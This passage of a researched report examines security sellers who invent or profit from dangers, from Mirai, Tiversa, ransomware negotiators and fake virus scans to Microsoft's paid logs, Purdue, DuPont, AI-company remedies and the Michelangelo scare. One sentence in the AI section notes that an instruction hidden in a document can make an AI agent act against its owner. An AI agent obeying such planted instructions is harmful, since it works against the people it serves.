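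The pleas establish that the founders of ProTraf, a DDoS protection company, built and used one of the largest DDoS weapons of its day. Krebs says they used it to find customers, but the Justice Department's announcements of the pleas and sentences never mention ProTraf. The Rutgers case gives his account some support, because the attacker had publicly taunted the university and urged it to buy DDoS protection. But the men had other uses for Mirai. PBS's *Massive 2016 botnet attack traced to video game grudges* describes it as a way to gain an advantage in the business of hosting Minecraft servers. The income they admitted to came from advertising fraud, in which hijacked devices simulated people clicking on ads. The fraud brought in about 200 bitcoin, then worth over $180,000.

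None of the three men went to prison. In September 2018 a judge in Alaska gave them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000. The US Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* credits them with extensive help in other investigations. A month later a New Jersey judge ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million for the Rutgers attacks and spend six months confined at home, according to the US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m*. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that the $8.6 million was Rutgers's own estimate of its costs. Jha had meanwhile found a job at another cybersecurity company.

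Unlike most fabricated dangers, Mirai remained a threat after the sellers stopped, because anybody could now run the code. On 21 October 2016, Mirai botnets run by other people attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit for much of the day. A competitor of ProTraf could then truthfully have warned its customers about Mirai.

### Tiversa and LabMD

Tiversa, a Pittsburgh security company, searched file-sharing networks for confidential documents that businesses had exposed by accident, and sold those businesses help. In 2008 it found a file from LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, with the names, Social Security numbers and insurance details of about 9,000 patients. A LabMD computer had been running LimeWire, a file-sharing program. LabMD thought Tiversa was trying to pressure it into buying its services, and refused. Tiversa then passed its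 findings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, which investigated LabMD and eventually brought a case over its data security.

Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa investigator, testified in that case after the Justice Department granted him immunity. ZwillGen's *FTC v LabMD* (2015), an article by a law firm, quotes the judge's summary of the testimony. Wallace described a business that set out to "monetize" the documents it downloaded. He said Tiversa would tell a company that its file had spread across the internet when that wasn't necessarily true, and would alter its own database to make the file appear to have turned up at the internet addresses of known identity thieves. He testified that he invented four such addresses for the LabMD file on the orders of Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback. He also said that Tiversa reported LabMD to the FTC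 in retaliation for the lost sale.

In November 2015 the FTC's chief administrative law judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency hadn't shown that the company's practices harmed patients or were likely to. According to the FTC's announcement, Chappell gave Tiversa's evidence no weight, calling it "unreliable" and "not credible", and found Wallace's contrary testimony credible. ZwillGen's article goes further and treats the evidence as falsified. Chappell decided whom to believe, but Tiversa wasn't on trial.

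Tiversa denied all of the accusations. According to SC Magazine's *Administrative judge dismisses FTC case against LabMD*, the company said that Wallace had a troubling background and that it was shocking anyone accepted his version. It had already sued Wallace, LabMD and LabMD's founder for defamation. As a former employee testifying under immunity, Wallace was far from an ideal witness, though immunity did let him admit to fabricating evidence himself. The accusation also had some support from the staff of a congressional committee, who had obtained documents including Boback's emails and concluded that Tiversa "routinely provided falsified information" to federal agencies.

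In July 2016 the full Commission reversed Chappell's decision in favour of LabMD and held that the company's security had been unlawfully lax. In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order because the order required a reasonable security programme without identifying any particular practice LabMD had to stop. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was unfair to consumers.

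Neither ruling cleared Tiversa. The Commission reasoned that exposing medical records is harmful even if no thief obtains them. Its staff had already said their case rested on matters such as poor passwords and outdated operating systems, not on information from Tiversa. LabMD did have a leak, but if Wallace told the truth, Tiversa invented its claim that criminals had exploited it. A buyer who checked only whether the file was exposed would have confirmed the leak but not learned whether criminals had found it.

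After LabMD refused to pay, the FTC pursued it, whereas in an ordinary protection racket the racketeer would have done so himself. LabMD closed before the litigation ended. One of the agency's own commissioners, Thomas Rosch, had warned in 2012 against relying on evidence from a firm with a financial interest in exposing sensitive files.

### The BlackCat responders

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and then sell the victim the key. Victims often hire firms to investigate the break-in and negotiate the ransom, and three employees of such firms joined the attackers.

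Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint, in Chicago. In 2023 all three became affiliates of BlackCat, a gang whose developers supplied ransomware to other criminals in return for 20% of any ransom. According to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, Goldberg broke into networks, Martin stole and encrypted the data, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* lists five targets, including a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office whose patient data was leaked. Only one target, a medical company in Florida, paid a ransom, of about $1.2 million. In these attacks the men profited from the ransom, and the scheme prosecutors described did not involve their employers'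 services.

Martino's second scheme, unlike the first, depended on the day job. While negotiating for five DigitalMint clients, Martino secretly told the BlackCat attackers how much the clients' insurance would cover and how much the clients were willing to pay. The attackers paid Martino for the information. In a hospitality company's negotiation, Martino advised them to "keep denying our offers" until the insurer's maximum became clear, and the company paid $16.48 million. Shops in the Austrian repair experiment charged more when a customer merely mentioned having insurance, while these attackers also knew the policy limit.

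The five clients paid a total of $75.25 million, from $213,000 for a medical company to $26.79 million for a nonprofit. That total overstates the damage Martino did, though press reports often attach it to Martino, because the clients might have paid much of it anyway. Nobody has published an estimate of the difference. Early coverage also went further than the facts Martino later admitted. CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks*, written when prosecutors brought the charges, portrays Martino as both the clients' negotiator and the criminal behind the attacks on them. According to American Banker's description of the statement of facts that Martino and prosecutors agreed for the plea, Martino's role against the five was to sell their secrets.

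All three pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in the spring of 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that authorities seized $10 million of Martino's assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat.

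Prosecutors did not accuse either employer. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* describes Martino's leaks as made without DigitalMint's knowledge or permission, and quotes an official who counts the company among those he harmed. DigitalMint fired Martino the day after the department told it about the investigation, and Sygnia said it fired Goldberg as soon as it learned of the matter. The case is therefore not an example of security companies attacking their own customers.

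DigitalMint gave one negotiator a client's most valuable secrets and didn't notice that they were reaching the other side. It says it has since strengthened its controls. It declined to tell CyberScoop whether it had refunded the five clients, citing confidentiality. It also wouldn't explain how it came to be hired for those negotiations, but pointed out that the charges don't allege that Martino brought the clients in.

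Two other American prosecutions concern ransomware recovery firms that allegedly faked the remedy. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Zohar Pinhasi, the owner of MonsterCloud, with fraud. The company advertised that it could recover files without paying criminals. According to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), it secretly paid more than $8 million in ransoms and billed clients over $19 million. In one instance it allegedly paid about $8,200 and charged about $150,000. Greig (2026), in *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers*, recounts that Pinhasi denied lying to clients when ProPublica investigated the company in 2019. The clients faced a real threat from outside the company, so if the charges are true, MonsterCloud deceived them only about its product.

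In the other case, also still only an accusation, the FBI used a method much like the economists' field experiments. *Data recovery firm co-founder accused of cashing in on ransomware victims* (Markovic, 2026) describes how agents posed as both a company hit by ransomware and the criminal holding its data. The co-founder of a recovery firm in Florida allegedly paid the fake criminal about $6,000 for the key, then charged the fake victim about $13,260 for "decryption". A real client would have seen only its own payment to the firm.

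### Fake virus scans

Falsely telling a customer that an attack has already happened is easier than carrying one out, which takes skill and risks prison. Innovative Marketing, a company registered in Belize with offices in Ukraine, made this false claim on a very large scale in the 2000s to sell products such as WinFixer and XP Antivirus. Its online advertisements showed a fake scan of the visitor's computer. The scan always reported dangerous files, whatever was on the machine, and the company urged the visitor to buy software for roughly $40 to $60 to remove them.

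The FTC sued in December 2008, alleging that the scheme had deceived more than a million people. Several defendants never contested the case and lost by default. One defendant, Kristy Ross, went to trial, and in 2012 a federal court held her liable for about $163 million and banned her from selling security software. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014. The $163 million is what consumers lost, and the FTC recovered much less. Another defendant and his father, for example, gave up $8.2 million in a settlement.

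Office Depot, an American chain of office-supply shops, is a more surprising case than Innovative Marketing because it could not disappear if customers complained. From 2009 to 2016 its shops offered a free or cheap computer check-up, using a program from the technical-support company Support.com. Before the scan, an employee asked the customer four questions, such as whether the computer was slow or often crashed. According to the FTC's complaint, if the customer answered yes to any of them, the program reported signs of malicious software regardless of what the scan found. The shops then sold repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

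The complaint alleged that staff had warned managers about this as early as 2012. The practice became a public scandal in 2016, when reporters from KIRO, a Seattle television station, took brand-new computers to several shops and were told that some had symptoms of infection. In March 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million, and the FTC used the money for refunds. Neither company admitted the allegations, and no court found that either had deceived anyone.

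The two schemes look alike on the screen, but Innovative Marketing's advertisements involved no diagnosis at all. Office Depot's questions had some bearing on whether a computer was infected, because malicious software can slow a computer down. Some of the customers who bought a repair presumably needed one, and a shop assistant reading out the result might have believed it.

### What these cases can show

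The cases show that security sellers sometimes fabricate dangers, and that even established companies can be accused of it. In most of the cases, the seller controlled the evidence that a danger existed. Tiversa kept the database, and Support.com wrote the scan. In the Mirai case, the victims could see the attack but not who was behind it. A protection seller who carries out such an attack can escape notice if there are many other possible suspects.

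Usually, only someone who knew the truth independently of the seller could expose the deception. Wallace had worked at Tiversa. The KIRO reporters knew that their computers were new, and the FBI agents knew that the ransomware gang didn't exist because they were posing as it. Ordinary customers had no such knowledge, and many were satisfied, since a healthy computer still works well after an unnecessary cleaning.

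Some AI safety products share the first of these conditions. A company that sells guardrails may offer to scan a customer's chatbot for weaknesses and then recommend its own product, and some companies that sell AI-text detectors also sell rewriting meant to evade them. A simple check, based on KIRO's method, is to request a scan of a dummy chatbot that has no access to data and gives the same harmless reply to every message. If the scan reports that the dummy leaks secrets, the finding is fake. A clean result would prove less, because a dishonest seller could still exaggerate the weaknesses that every real chatbot has.

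Court records don't show how often sellers fabricate dangers, because only detected cases reach a court and the files don't show what share is detected. Ten known cases would imply about twenty in total if investigators catch half of all such sellers, but about a thousand if they catch one in a hundred. The known cases are also likely to be the clumsier ones, in which somebody attacked a journalist, fell out with an employee or ran the same trick in hundreds of shops. Even then detection was slow. Office Depot's check-up ran for about seven years, and the charges against MonsterCloud's owner came seven years after the press investigation.

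Turning a count of convictions into a rate would also require knowing how many security sellers could have made or invented a threat but didn't, and those sellers leave no court record either. The cases therefore can't show how likely it is that any particular AI company is making up a threat.

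## Company records of firms that sold remedies for dangers in their own products

Microsoft makes the operating system that most companies and government agencies use, and it also sells them security services. Critics accuse it of leaving weaknesses in its main product and charging customers for protection against the results, but not of inventing attacks, as the sellers of fake virus scans did. The danger is therefore in its own product, and the incentive is the same as in the add-on example, where the vendor earned more by leaving a flaw than by repairing it. Company documents, official reviews and former employees can sometimes show whether a firm acted on that incentive.

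### Microsoft and the arsonist charge

The Democratic senator Ron Wyden (2025) asked the FTC in a September letter to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". He wrote that Microsoft had become "like an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims", and that it had a multibillion-dollar side business selling security add-ons to organisations that could afford them.

Wyden's main example was a ransomware attack on Ascension, one of the largest non-profit hospital systems in the United States. Ascension told Wyden's staff that the attack began in February 2024, when a contractor using an Ascension laptop clicked on a malicious link in the results of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The attackers moved from that laptop to administrator accounts, sent ransomware to thousands of other computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients. Wyden blamed the attack's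 spread on a default setting under which Windows still accepted RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that specialists had long considered unsafe. Windows also supported a much stronger method but didn't require it. Customers could change the setting, but Wyden pointed out that most organisations never change default settings.

Wyden's staff had raised the problem with Microsoft in July 2024. That October, the company published advice and promised an update to disable the old method. Wyden complained that Microsoft had posted the advice on a Friday afternoon, in highly technical language, in an obscure part of its website. He also complained that the update still hadn't arrived eleven months later.

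Microsoft disputed Wyden's account of what caused the Ascension attack. According to American Banker's *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'* (2025), a spokesperson said that the old method made up less than 0.1% of the company's traffic, that Microsoft discouraged its use, and that switching it off completely "would break many customer systems". The 0.1% figure is a weaker defense than it seems, because an attacker only needs the method to be available, however rarely it appears in ordinary traffic. If so few systems relied on it, switching it off should also have been manageable, although even 0.1% could include machines that a hospital can't easily replace.

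Microsoft then changed the default. It announced the plan in December 2025 in *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication*. The timetable in its *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) began with warnings in January 2026 and moved in April to a safer default, which customers could still reverse. The last stage started on 14 July, almost two years after Wyden's staff first asked. Customers with old equipment can still choose to allow RC4. The security specialist Bruce Schneier notes in *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (2025) that the technique used against Ascension had been public since 2014.

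Microsoft knew about the flaw and was slow to repair it. But Wyden's letter offers no evidence that the company kept the old default in order to sell security services, as the comparison to an arsonist implies. Customers could have changed the setting without buying anything, and the repair eventually came in regular Windows updates. Either fear of breaking customers' systems or neglect would explain the delay.

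Wyden was right about the size of Microsoft's security business. CRN's *Microsoft Says 15,000 Partners Are Driving Its $20 Billion Security Business* traces its annual revenue from $10 billion in January 2021 to $15 billion a year later and $20 billion in January 2023, about a tenth of Microsoft's total revenue. These figures don't show profit, and they include some revenue from protecting products Microsoft didn't make.

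The SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, provides better evidence about motive. Russian hackers used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from American agencies. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft engineer had warned about the flaw for years, and that product leaders dismissed the warnings because they feared that admitting the weakness would hurt the company's chances of winning a huge government cloud contract. If that account is right, Microsoft held back a repair to protect sales of its main product, not to sell protection against the flaw.

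### Paying extra to see the intruder

The charge of creating a problem and selling the fix fits better with how Microsoft used to sell security logs, which record events such as who opened which mailbox and when. Without these logs, a customer may never learn that an attack happened, though the logs don't stop attacks.

Microsoft kept its more advanced security tools, including the detailed logs, for its most expensive licence. For government customers this was the G5, which retailed for nearly 60% more than the G3 that many agencies used. At a congressional hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether this was a profit centre. Smith answered that Microsoft was a for-profit company and that "everything that we do is designed to generate a return", apart from its philanthropy.

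That summer the Biden administration asked Microsoft to include the advanced tools in the government's existing licences. An executive told ProPublica that the company would not consider giving them away permanently. Microsoft offered agencies the G5 tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. Former salespeople said the company expected agencies to keep the tools and pay once the free period ended, because removing them would be expensive. Two former sales leaders compared the offer to a drug dealer's free samples. Many agencies did keep the tools and pay, including the Defense Department, which had resisted the upgrade for years.

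Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, said the company's only goal was to meet an urgent government request, and agencies were free to choose other suppliers. He also said that G5 sales had been slow before SolarWinds because agencies wrongly thought they were already secure, and that the attack was a wake-up call. He may well be right about the agencies, but his account also means that an attack through a flaw in one Microsoft product helped to sell another.

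In 2023, hackers linked to China got into government email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The State Department noticed because it had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that monitored a log of mailbox access. In a passage quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the breach, found that the department could see this log only because it had bought the more expensive G5 licence. An agency with the cheaper licence could not have set up this alert because it would not have had the log.

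In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would stop charging extra for many of these logs. According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, ordinary customers would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types that had previously required the premium subscription, and Microsoft would keep the records for 180 days instead of 90. The director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said that CISA had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year, so the breach can't be the whole explanation. The rollout reached all civilian federal agencies only after a six-month pilot. When CISA announced this, it repeated its principle that technology providers should supply "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge". Microsoft still sells a premium tier with longer storage and more analysis.

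Providing the logs probably wasn't too expensive for Microsoft. Its systems could already produce them, and the company could evidently afford to include them. Storage does cost money, and Microsoft argued that customers differ in which logs they want and where they want to keep them. But customers who didn't pay the fee couldn't see some attacks on a service that Microsoft ran.

### Project Tango

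Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, which it had marketed as less addictive than other painkillers. In 2014 and 2015 Purdue considered expanding into addiction treatment, a plan it code-named Project Tango. The plan became public through a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts. Most press accounts rely on the complaint, in which the state selected the most damaging passages from the company's files. Some of the underlying documents are available as exhibits the state filed in court, although many pages are missing.

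The fullest record is a set of slides for a committee of Purdue's board, dated February 2015. Another company had approached Purdue about a joint venture to acquire Suboxone film, a strip that dissolves under the tongue and contains buprenorphine, which reduces craving for opioids. The slides describe the film as the market leader in addiction medicine and present such treatment as safe, cost-effective and able to reduce overdoses. A diagram of patients' path through treatment starts with opioid painkillers and heroin, and shows 40–60% of patients relapsing within a year. Opioid painkillers, the kind of product Purdue already sold, therefore appear in the diagram as a source of customers for the film.

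Emails from September 2014 reveal more about attitudes. A study had found that buprenorphine put more young children in hospital, per patient prescribed it, than any other prescription medicine. Kathe Sackler, a board member whose family owned Purdue, asked for immediate attention to the news. Mark Timney, the chief executive, replied that the problem lay with generic tablets, not the film, "which is positive for Tango". Purdue's head of health policy added that any accidental swallowing by a child was a cause for concern.

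CNN's *Purdue Pharma sought secret plan to become 'end-to-end pain provider,' lawsuit alleges* (2019) reports that the state's complaint alleged Purdue illustrated the business with a picture of a hole labelled "Pain treatment", with "Opioid addiction treatment" at the bottom. BuzzFeed News' *The Billionaire Family Behind OxyContin Explored Profiting Off People Addicted To Opioids* quotes staff calling addiction "an attractive market" with a large unmet need. It also reports that the Sacklers agreed to end the project in March 2015, and that the complaint gave no reason.

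Purdue Pharma (2019) answered that the state had made ordinary due diligence look bad, since the drug was already on the market and Purdue never bought it. The company is right that it considered Project Tango but didn't carry it out. Its interest continued, though, and the exhibits include a December 2016 email to members of the Sackler family with a presentation on Braeburn, a company with a newly approved buprenorphine implant.

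If Purdue had bought Suboxone film, patients would at first have been no better or worse off, because the medicine works and another company was already selling it. The harm would have come from Purdue having less reason to prevent addiction. A company that sells only painkillers may lose a customer who goes into treatment, but one that also sells the treatment earns from the patient either way.

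Purdue sold one remedy for a danger in its own product. In 2010 it replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and so harder to snort or inject. Purdue said it had spent more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on the new version. The FDA, the American drug regulator, later refused to approve generic copies of the original because it judged the new version safer, so the change also kept cheaper competitors out of the market.

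An internal Purdue email from May 2017 summarises a draft report by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost. For every 100,000 patients over five years, ICER estimated that the new version would prevent 3,082 cases of abuse and add $511 million to medical costs, or about $166,000 for each case prevented. The price of such drugs would have to fall by 39% for them to pay for themselves. Purdue's chief medical officer called the report disappointing, objected that insurers dominated ICER's funding and board, and described an "action plan" of critical press articles and supportive statements from outside organisations. Purdue may have had a point about insurers, who gain if expensive drugs look like poor value, but it also had an interest in disputing an outside estimate of its own remedy. The economists Abby Alpert,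 David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that many users had switched to heroin, and saw no sign that total overdose deaths had fallen.

Some nineteenth-century sellers did what people suspected Purdue of planning. In Undark, the historian Jonathan Jones describes Samuel Collins of Indiana, who sold a "Painless Opium Antidote" to people addicted to opiates. In 1876 a sceptical doctor had chemists analyse it. They found enough morphine to keep its users addicted, but Collins still stayed in business for decades.

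### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont also profited from replacing its own harmful product, but in its case outsiders established that the danger was real and that the remedy worked. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and break apart in sunlight. The chlorine released would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because each reaction leaves it free to start another.

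DuPont played down the danger of its CFCs. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, then argued for more than a decade that the evidence wasn't good enough. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, and hardly anyone would pay extra for a refrigerator to protect an ozone layer that everyone shares.

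In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that reactive chlorine rose where ozone fell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC production by half. But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic reductions. Later that month an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

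DuPont benefited from the ban on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while substitutes were harder to make and sold for more. *There's Money in the Air*, a 1997 paper by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, argued that this helps to explain why DuPont came to support international controls. During the negotiations, some European officials suspected such a motive and thought the American concern for ozone might be a commercial plot. Even if they were right about DuPont's motives, those motives didn't affect the ozone layer, which had been measured with instruments the company didn't own.

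Some early substitutes for CFCs also damaged ozone slightly, and others are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. But CFC production has almost ended. According to a 2022 United Nations-backed assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

A customer in 1980 who relied on DuPont to warn about CFCs would have been warned too late. The company had a reason to play down the danger while it sold CFCs, but having a new product to sell gave it a reason to take the danger seriously.

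### AI companies on both sides

Several AI companies, or the people who run them, now sell both a product and a remedy for its misuse, though the terms vary considerably.

| Main product | Remedy | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models | World ID, an identity check from a separate company that Altman co-founded | Free to users |
| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | A detector for audio made with ElevenLabs | Free at its launch in 2023 |
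| Resemble AI's voice cloning | A detector for fake audio from any source | Extra |
| OpenAI's models | A filter that flags harmful text and images | Free to developers |
| Amazon's models and cloud service | Guardrails for AI applications | Extra, charged by the amount of text checked |
| Microsoft's Copilot and AI agents | Agent 365, which monitors and controls a company's agents | Extra, at $15 per user a month when Microsoft announced the price in 2026 |

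Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose models can write convincing messages under any number of invented names. He also co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, formerly Worldcoin. World scans a person's iris with a device called the Orb and issues a World ID, which lets websites check that an account belongs to a unique human. Users pay nothing, and in many countries they have received some of the project's cryptocurrency for signing up. The project originally set aside about a quarter of that currency for the company's staff, investors and reserves, so they stand to gain if demand for proof of humanity grows.

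When World launched in 2023, Altman and his co-founder Alex Blania presented it as a way to tell people from AI online, whoever had built the AI. This is a reasonable answer to part of the charge that Altman is selling a fix for a problem he helped create, because bots were a problem before ChatGPT and most would remain if OpenAI closed. OpenAI doesn't own World, so the conflict of interest is mainly Altman's. But unlike an ordinary seller of identity checks, he can influence how fast one large source of the problem grows. Regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered World to stop collecting iris scans because of concerns about privacy and consent, not because they thought the need for World was invented.

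Most people who need a remedy for voice cloning are not customers of the companies that sell it. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Researchers traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. Anyone can use the company's free detector, but it only detects audio made with ElevenLabs' own tools, so a clip that passes could still have been made with another cloning program.

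Resemble AI sells businesses a separate detection product that covers fakes made with other companies' tools as well as its own. It says its experience of generating voices helps it spot fake ones, which is plausible because it can make as many fakes as it needs to train a detector. In 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Resemble and Descript, made cloning without consent harder, though the testers could get around their safeguards. Resemble therefore looks better than ElevenLabs on prevention but worse on the price of detection.

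Paid tools for AI agents are the closest parallel to Microsoft's logs. An agent can read email, open files and take actions, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document can make it act against its owner. A company that buys agents from Microsoft and then buys Agent 365 to keep track of them is paying the same supplier twice. Microsoft replies that customers run agents from many makers and want to control them all in one place, and Agent 365 does cover other companies' agents. Amazon's guardrails also work with models that Amazon didn't make. To that extent, both firms are selling protection against dangers in other companies' products. Microsoft's argument hardly applies to a customer who uses only Microsoft's agents.

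### Should the remedy cost extra?

Makers of a product often know its weaknesses best, and some argue that this gives them something like a duty to sell protection for it. Microsoft sees attacks across millions of machines, and a lab can train a safeguard into a model in ways an outside firm can't. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defence, is based on similar reasoning. A rule against selling such protection would leave customers with less of it.

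But a maker's superior knowledge of its product is a reason to repair it and warn people about it, but it doesn't justify charging for the fix. Few people would accept a carmaker selling brakes separately because it knows the most about them. American Banker reports that Clarissa Banks, head of information security at the payments company Deluxe, has similarly complained that cloud providers often charge extra for "foundational controls".

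Whether a protection should be sold separately depends partly on what it costs to provide to each customer. Round-the-clock monitoring by human analysts might cost a supplier 50 a year per customer, and save a hospital 200 in expected losses but a village chess club only 5. Including it in the base product would make the club pay 50 for something worth 5 to it, so selling it separately is better for both. Once a supplier has developed a safer default setting, however, providing it to another customer costs almost nothing. Charging for it mainly keeps protection away from customers who could have had it cheaply.

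The calculation also changes when outsiders bear the harm or share the benefit. Ascension's patients had no say in how Windows was configured, and a hospital may not count all of their losses when deciding what to buy. The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion with a log it had paid for, and its discovery also alerted Microsoft to attacks on other organisations. If each customer weighs only its own benefit, too few will buy the log. The same reasoning supports free detection of cloned voices, at least those made with a company's own product, because the person who gets the fake call never chose that product.

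Critics of Microsoft sometimes overlook a drawback of including security in the main product. If a dominant company adds its security products to software that everybody already has, independent security firms may lose their customers, and buyers lose an outside opinion on how safe the main product is. An executive told ProPublica that when Microsoft planned its free offer to the government, insiders were mindful of concerns about giving away products that smaller companies sell. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the FTC was asking Microsoft's rivals about the company's bundling of security, identity and AI software into products such as Windows and Office. The antitrust investigation began before Wyden's letter, and the agency hadn't reached a decision.

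On 16 October 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, according to the CMA's *business software and cloud services* (2026) page. Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026) reports that this could allow the CMA to intervene in how Microsoft bundles its products. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* notes that the investigation's original scope included Microsoft's security software.

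Microsoft can therefore face complaints both for charging for security and for giving it away. The two complaints can be reconciled because "security" covers different things. Safe defaults and readable logs are parts of a working product, and a rival's monitoring service can use the logs as well as Microsoft's own can. A full monitoring service competes with other firms' products, and customers are better off if they can choose between them. An AI agent could likewise come with a record of what it did, while firms compete to provide the service that analyses the record.

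## Past technology scares compared with what happened

Warnings about computers sometimes come with a date, so anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. The Michelangelo virus was due to wipe hard disks around the world on 6 March 1992. Many people expected failures on 1 January 2000 in computers that stored only the last two digits of the year. Both days passed fairly quietly, and people still disagree about whether the warnings exaggerated the danger or helped remove it.

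### Michelangelo

If someone started a PC with a Michelangelo-infected floppy disk in the drive, the virus copied itself to the hard disk, and from there to any writable floppy used later. It did nothing else until the computer's clock reached 6 March, when it overwrote so much of the hard disk that the owner had little hope of recovering the data. Cluley (2012), in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, adds that a bug prevented this on many older PCs. The danger came from outside the antivirus companies, since an unknown programmer had written the virus. Some other companies spread it by accident, including Intel, which shipped 839 infected copies of a program.

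The Michelangelo virus scare is mostly remembered for the claim that five million computers were infected. Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, traced the figure day by day. In late January John McAfee, who ran the largest antivirus company, said there had been about 6,000 reports of the virus in the previous year. Each report came from a site that might have one machine or 100, so the reports covered at most 600,000 machines. On 11 February Reuters reported McAfee's estimate that five million computers had the virus. Ten days later a manager at Central Point, a competitor, gave the Associated Press the same figure, and by 2 March the agency was reporting it without attribution.

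McAfee later said that reporters had ignored half of the answer. According to Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee claimed to have told them "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". A former colleague, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, remembered the range as 5,000 to 5 million and said McAfee had offered it to show that nobody had the data. Either range amounts to admitting ignorance, and reporters who printed only the top figure share the blame. But on 2 March McAfee also told *Today* show viewers, without giving a range, that "there are over a million systems infected now".

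McAfee told Smith that the estimate was based on a study that found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. If those sites had come to an antivirus company's attention because they had viruses, the study is weak evidence of how common the virus was elsewhere.

McAfee also denied seeking publicity, saying "I never contacted a single reporter". Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant in California, did call reporters. He admitted hoping for business and said the calls brought in one client. People who weren't selling a fix also inflated the danger. Klaus Brunnstein, a professor at Hamburg University whose laboratory gave away a removal tool, estimated that a quarter of American PCs had the virus. That would be about 15 million machines, three times McAfee's highest figure.

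The usual estimate of the damage, 5,000 to 10,000 machines, comes from Alan Solomon, a British antivirus developer. Infosecurity Magazine's writer didn't know how Solomon arrived at it. McAfee himself estimated 10,000 afterwards, by counting calls from victims and guessing that 5% had called. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs.

The scare was good for antivirus sales. Quittner (1992) reported in *Software Hard Sell* that they rose by 3,000% at Egghead, a large discount chain, and fivefold at Norton, one of McAfee's main competitors. Norton hadn't made extra copies beforehand, which suggests that it, at least, didn't plan the scare. McAfee wouldn't disclose sales figures and said the episode had cost it money because staff spent their time giving free advice. This could be true, since people could copy McAfee's programs and pay later, and only about a tenth of users of such software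 ever paid. But corporate customers did pay, and a sales agent said that so many people called about the software that others couldn't get through. That October, according to Cluley, McAfee raised $42 million by selling shares.

McAfee attributed the low damage partly to the precautions people had taken. The Roanoke Times' *Virus Doesn't Live Up to Its Billing* (1992) reports that Symantec, which owned Norton, gave away more than 250,000 copies of a program to remove the virus, and that some people left their computers off for the day.

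The warnings may have prevented most of the damage, but only if McAfee's low figure was much closer to the truth than the high one. If five million machines had the virus and 10,000 lost data, precautions must have saved 99.8% of the infected machines within a few weeks. That is very hard to believe, even allowing for the PCs on which the virus didn't work, because many owners had no antivirus software. If 50,000 machines had it, precautions need only have saved 80%, which is possible.

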